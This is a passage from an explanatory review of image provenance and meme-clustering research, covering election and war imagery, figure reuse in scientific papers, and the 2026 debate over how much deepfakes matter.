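Training data is also scarce. NIST (2020) named the lack of large, varied provenance datasets as one of the main obstacles to better methods, and Zhang and colleagues had only 118 usable Reddit graphs for both training and testing.

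### A faster pipeline with stored relationships

Lai and colleagues dropped the spanning tree in their 2025 pipeline because it links every image it receives, including distractors. Their system searches with one compact description per image, then uses a network to check whether each result shares content with the query, and discards those that don't.

A second network uses JPEG compression to determine which image came first. A photo that someone has edited and saved again has been compressed twice, while its source has been compressed once. A separate network removes the compression traces from each picture. The system then subtracts each cleaned picture from its uncleaned version and compares what is left.

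This worked well on images from Reddit, where most files are JPEGs. In an oracle test, its directed edge overlap was 0.263, against 0.083 for both the 2018 method and that of Zhang and colleagues. On the 2017 NIST data, where about 80% of related pairs include a non-JPEG file, it scored 0.205, slightly below the 0.220 of Zhang and colleagues' method.

The pipeline's much higher end-to-end scores come largely from its last step, which looks up relationships already stored in the database and adds them to the graph. The table shows directed edge overlap when each system starts from the first 50 search results.

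| Test set | 2018 method | Zhang and colleagues | 2025 pipeline without stored links | Full 2025 pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST 2017 | 0.084 | 0.087 | 0.293 | 0.657 |
| NIST 2018 | 0.049 | 0.102 | 0.184 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.401 | 0.587 |

Scores this high are possible only if most of the stored links are correct. To get the same benefit, a platform would first have to solve the original problem of working out those links.

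The Reddit test also suited the pipeline, which compares candidates only with the query. The queries had direct links to 44 of their 54 related images on average, so linking every image to the query was often right. An investigator is more likely to start from an edited picture with only one or two direct relatives.

Lai and colleagues measured about 2.3 seconds per analysis with ten million images in the database, although their abstract gives 3.0 seconds. They compare this with 12 minutes for the 2018 method, a figure they took from the earlier paper and did not measure on their own machines. Much of the time saved comes from the stored links, which reduce the comparisons needed for 100 search results from 5,050, if every pair were compared, to 100.

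## Memes, scientific papers and what detecting an edit does not settle

A provenance graph records copying, so it suits images that people made from one another. Many memes aren't made that way. In Indonesia's 2019 election, voters dipped a finger in ink so that nobody could vote twice, and many posted a photo of the finger to encourage others to vote. The photos belong to the same meme, but each one is an original, so a provenance graph would have no arrows between them.

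For memes, Scheirer's group therefore replaced graphs with clusters of images that have something visible in common. *Automatic Discovery of Meme Genres with Diverse Appearances* (Theisen, Brogan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes remixing, in which people edit an existing picture, from mimicry, in which they re-enact it. Forgery detection helps with neither, since most people who make memes don't hide their edits.

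### Sorting two million election images

The method starts with the same kind of compressed index as the provenance search, with 2,500 SURF keypoints per image. It then builds a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column for every image. Because filling the whole table for two million images would take about two trillion comparisons, the software picks a random tenth of the images as queries, retrieves the 100 best matches for each and enters their OS2OS scores. This fills about 20 million cells and leaves the rest at zero.

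The last step, spectral clustering, treats the table as a network in which each score is the strength of a link. It uses the table's main eigenvectors to give every image coordinates that place images with strong direct or indirect links close together. A standard method called k-means then divides the images into a chosen number of clusters.

The method can group images that share nothing with each other by linking them indirectly. For example, a photo of an inked finger and a photo of a party logo can end up in the same cluster because a third photo shows both. But each image can belong to only one cluster, even if it contains two themes.

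Theisen and colleagues collected 174,328 images from Twitter and about 1.85 million from Instagram between May 2018 and May 2019. CekFakta, an Indonesian fact-checking organization, helped them choose the hashtags and accounts. The software sorted the images into 7,691 clusters, processing about 10,000 images an hour.

Two million images were too many to label by hand, so the group checked the result by paying online workers to pick the odd one out of five images, four from one cluster and one from another. The workers were right 51.21% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. If workers who saw no theme guessed at random, they saw one in only about 39% of the questions, so the average doesn't establish Theisen and colleagues' conclusion that most of the clusters had a recognizable theme.

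A second test, on 44,612 images, produced a higher score of 62.42%. These images came from 100 clusters that student labelers had already judged to have a theme, so the score doesn't apply to the full collection.

The smaller test also compared the method with VGG, a neural network that describes each picture as a whole. VGG's clusters scored 80.61%, but about 95% of the images were in a single cluster, and most of the other clusters were tiny groups of near duplicates. When Theisen and colleagues weighted the scores by cluster size, VGG's score fell to 26.79%, while their method scored 57.25%.

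Most of the workers knew nothing about Indonesian politics, so the test measured only whether people could see what the images shared, not whether the images were true or why people had posted them. One cluster contains pictures with the claim that a truck had run over a man, along with a fact-checker's image showing that it hadn't. The claim and the correction use the same picture, so the software groups them together.

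Another cluster contains photos of vote tally sheets, which supporters of the losing candidate, Prabowo Subianto, posted as evidence of fraud. Theisen and colleagues write that it is difficult to tell whether anyone had altered the photos. Still, an investigator would probably not have found them by looking through two million images one at a time. The clusters also contain images that nobody was looking for, such as advertisements for a supplement claimed to make adults taller.

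### Images from the war in Ukraine

In *Motif Mining*, the group (Theisen, Gonzalez Cedre and colleagues, 2022) tried to combine the strengths of the two approaches by adding a 16-number summary of the whole picture to the description of each keypoint. Their software also keeps choosing new queries until every image has at least one link, whereas the earlier method could leave some images out.

They tested 84 versions of the method on the Indonesian images, the Reddit "Photoshop battles" and a new collection from the messaging service Telegram. Experts in Ukraine helped choose the Telegram channels, which provided 665,725 images from 2016 to early March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion. The tests used 16,433 of those images. One run found 851 groups of images, including one of military aircraft and one of a cartoon bear that an extremist channel used as its logo.

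The best version scored 79.91% in the odd-one-out test on the Telegram images and 93.81% on the Indonesian ones. Theisen and colleagues acknowledge that both scores are inflated. The clustering method put hard-to-place images into clusters of their own, and the test skipped clusters with fewer than four images. Many of the remaining clusters contained only near duplicates, which made the odd image easy to spot. For real use, Theisen and colleagues recommend a different clustering method that spreads the images more evenly.

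The comparison with the 2020 method is also too favorable to the new one. On the Reddit images, the paper reports a rise from 16.15% to 65.11%. But 16.15% is the older method's score weighted by cluster size, and its unweighted score was 72.39%. The new scores appear to be unweighted, and if so, the new method did slightly worse on this set. The Telegram collection is probably the paper's more lasting contribution.

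### Reused figures in scientific papers

Copying matters more in science than in memes, because a figure is supposed to record a particular experiment. *SILA* (Moreira, Cardenuto and colleagues, 2022) cites a US government count in which nearly 78% of research misconduct cases from 2011 to 2015 involved image manipulation. The paper presents SILA ("scientific image analysis"), a system built to help experts look for such manipulation. Scheirer and several partners from the SemaFor team, including Delp, Rocha and Bestagini, were coauthors.

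An analyst uploads suspect papers as PDFs. SILA extracts the figures and captions, splits each figure into panels and finds similar images across the papers. The analyst can then use it to search a single figure for cloned regions, or to build a provenance graph that shows how figures in different papers may be related.

To find cloned regions, SILA first removes the text, because repeated labels would otherwise count as copies. It then compares the panels in pairs and accepts a match only if it holds in both directions. This precaution matters for western blots, common figures that show proteins as dark bands, because genuine bands often look alike. SILA also combines two ways of describing image patches, because one missed copied cells and the other missed copies in blots.

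The provenance graph is a spanning tree based on matching keypoints, as in the group's earlier work. Publication dates determine the direction of each arrow, so none can run from a later paper to an earlier one. This rule is sensible, but an arrow can point the wrong way if a journal takes two years to publish a paper and another paper that reused one of its figures appears first.

Moreira and colleagues tested SILA on a new dataset of 988 papers, including 298 that journals had retracted over image problems. All scores run from 0 to 1.

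| Task | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting figures | Share of figures recovered | 0.71 |
| Splitting figures into panels | Overlap with panels marked by people | 0.48 |
| Finding similar panels | Share of top results that were relevant | 0.59 |
| Finding cloned regions | F1, which combines missed pixels and false alarms | 0.35 |
| Building graphs | Vertex overlap | 0.64 |
| Building graphs | Edge overlap, ignoring direction | 0.16 |

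The scores for cloned regions and graphs are low, partly because the reference answers came from retraction notices, which don't list every problem. One notice listed eight figures in seven papers. SILA found all eight and ten more, and Moreira and colleagues show that one of the ten shares a mirrored image with a figure in the notice. If all ten are genuine, SILA identified every figure correctly, but its vertex overlap would still be only 2 × 8 / (8 + 18), or 0.62.

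Some of the images SILA flags are legitimate. A western blot can be naturally symmetrical, which makes one half look like a copy of the other. Biologists also often photograph the same cells under different conditions and overlay the pictures in a "merge" panel, which repeats the earlier pictures. Only someone who knows the field can recognize these cases reliably.

Even when the reuse is real, the images rarely show why it happened. A researcher who picks the wrong file produces the same duplicate as one who invents an experiment. Researchers under investigation may also say that the match is a coincidence. *Estimating a Null Model of Scientific Image Reuse* (2020) proposes testing this defense by estimating how common an image patch's features are, and therefore how likely a chance match is. Such a test could rule out coincidence, but an investigator would need other evidence to distinguish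 carelessness from fraud, such as the original files, lab notebooks or a pattern across several papers.

For this reason, SILA leaves the decision to the expert. Moreira and colleagues also restricted the full system to identified users who sign an agreement, because they worried people would use it to make indiscriminate accusations.

SILA cannot detect a pasted region if the donor image isn't among the uploaded papers, and the 2022 version had no detector for AI-generated figures. A later paper, *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis*, uses provenance analysis to look for articles from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers.

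### Why video needs more than a search of its frames

Scheirer's group did far less with video, and its provenance systems work on still images.

An analyst could split a video into frames and run each one through the image search. This might well find the original footage, but a graph of individual frames doesn't record their order. Suppose a clip shows a protester throwing a bottle and then the police charging. If someone swaps the two shots, every frame still matches the original exactly, but the police seem to have charged first. Detecting the swap would require comparing whole sequences of frames. A new soundtrack could change the meaning just as much without altering any frames.

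### Popular fakes and perfect fakes

Yankoski, Scheirer and Weninger (2021) argued in *Meme Warfare*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that researchers were paying too much attention to sophisticated fakes and that countermeasures should target popular ones. Deepfakes, which are realistic images and videos made with AI, had not influenced the 2020 US presidential election despite many warnings, but cruder material had spread widely. One viral video seemed to show Joe Biden wearing a hidden wire during a debate, but the "wire" was a crease in his shirt.

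They also pointed out that social media platforms looked for harmful content mainly by analyzing text, which misses much of what people post as photos, videos and memes. Axios' *How memes became a major vehicle for misinformation* (2021) supports their emphasis. Most of the misinformation researchers were finding at the time put media in a false context. For example, a guitar pedal's circuit diagram went viral as the supposed plan of a 5G chip in the COVID-19 vaccine.

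Scheirer developed a more positive view of fakes in his book *A History of Fake Things on the Internet*, published in December 2023. In an interview that month for Nautilus' *Stop Worrying About Deepfakes* (2023), he described sending students to look for AI-doctored videos online. They found "memes all the way down", such as a fake Tom Cruise talking about handwashing. Scheirer also said that the feared effects on elections and political violence had not happened.

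The students' search is weak evidence about fakes in general, since the interview doesn't cover how many videos they found or how they searched. People also tend to share jokes publicly, while someone who makes a fake for fraud or blackmail may send it to only one person.

The argument combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence: detectors miss some edits, most edits are harmless, and unedited images can mislead. Better detectors would help only with missed edits. If most edits are harmless, even a perfect detector would mostly flag harmless pictures. It would also correctly label the Biden video as unedited, which some viewers might take as proof of the wire.

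### How the argument looks in 2026

The evidence that detectors miss edits has become stronger. WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that Hany Farid, one of the best-known researchers in digital forensics, said deepfakes now evade tools he created. *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), a PYMNTS summary of a New York Times profile, reports that he has also begun to fail the tests used in his own research on whether people can recognize fakes.

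These statements are one expert's judgment and don't include an error rate, but controlled tests are consistent with them. In the 2025 SAFE contest, even the winning speech detector missed most of the synthetic clips that the organizers had disguised. That result doesn't measure performance on fakes from social media.

Farid is still confident that he can solve almost any case, according to an excerpt from the profile posted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2026), but each investigation takes time. An average social media post gets half of its attention in the first 90 seconds, and Farid considers the contest over within about 20 minutes. A correct answer the next day may therefore come too late to change many minds.

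Finding the original can still expose an AI-made fake. In October 2026, an image appeared to show a football fan who looked like the late conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), published two days after the game, compared it with footage from the television broadcast, which showed a person with curly hair and a mustache. Online detectors also rated the image very likely AI-generated.

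The claim that most edits are harmless is harder to judge. Farid estimates that half of widely viewed internet content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (October 2026). This is consistent with Scheirer's view, since much of that content could be entertainment. But it weakens the contrast between popular and perfect fakes, because convincing fakes no longer require much skill and can easily become popular.

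A small share of fakes can also do serious harm. Hollingsworth (2026), in *The rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools*, reports that students are using AI to turn innocent photos of classmates into sexually explicit images. Such an image can devastate its target even if only a few dozen people see it. Focusing on popular fakes or searching public websites would miss these images, as well as the deepfakes that criminals use to defraud lenders, which need to fool only one company.

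Jokes and deception also overlap more than the students' finding might suggest. AI-generated videos of imaginary Catholic bishops confronting US immigration agents may look like satire, but the comments show that many viewers believed them, according to OSV News' *Deepfake Popes and Bishops Abound* (2026). During the 2026 war with Iran, pro-Iranian groups used AI-made content to mock President Trump and influence how people saw the war, as The Contrarian's *Why the Meme Wars are No Laughing Matter* notes, citing the Associated Press. In the 2023 interview, Scheirer mentioned that some people still take literally Jonathan Swift's satirical 1729 proposal to eat babies.

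Mike Masnick of Techdirt argued in August 2026 that the European Union's AI Act targets a threat that "never really materialized." That may be fair to say of the early fear that one fake video would swing an election, but it is a poor description of what is happening in schools.

The claim that unedited images can mislead has held up best, because it doesn't depend on how good the fakes or the detectors are. In February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people. Trump initially suggested that another country might have fired it, while Iran released a video as evidence that the missile was American, according to CBS News. A forensic check could help show whether the video was authentic, but investigators would need other evidence to tell who fired the missile.
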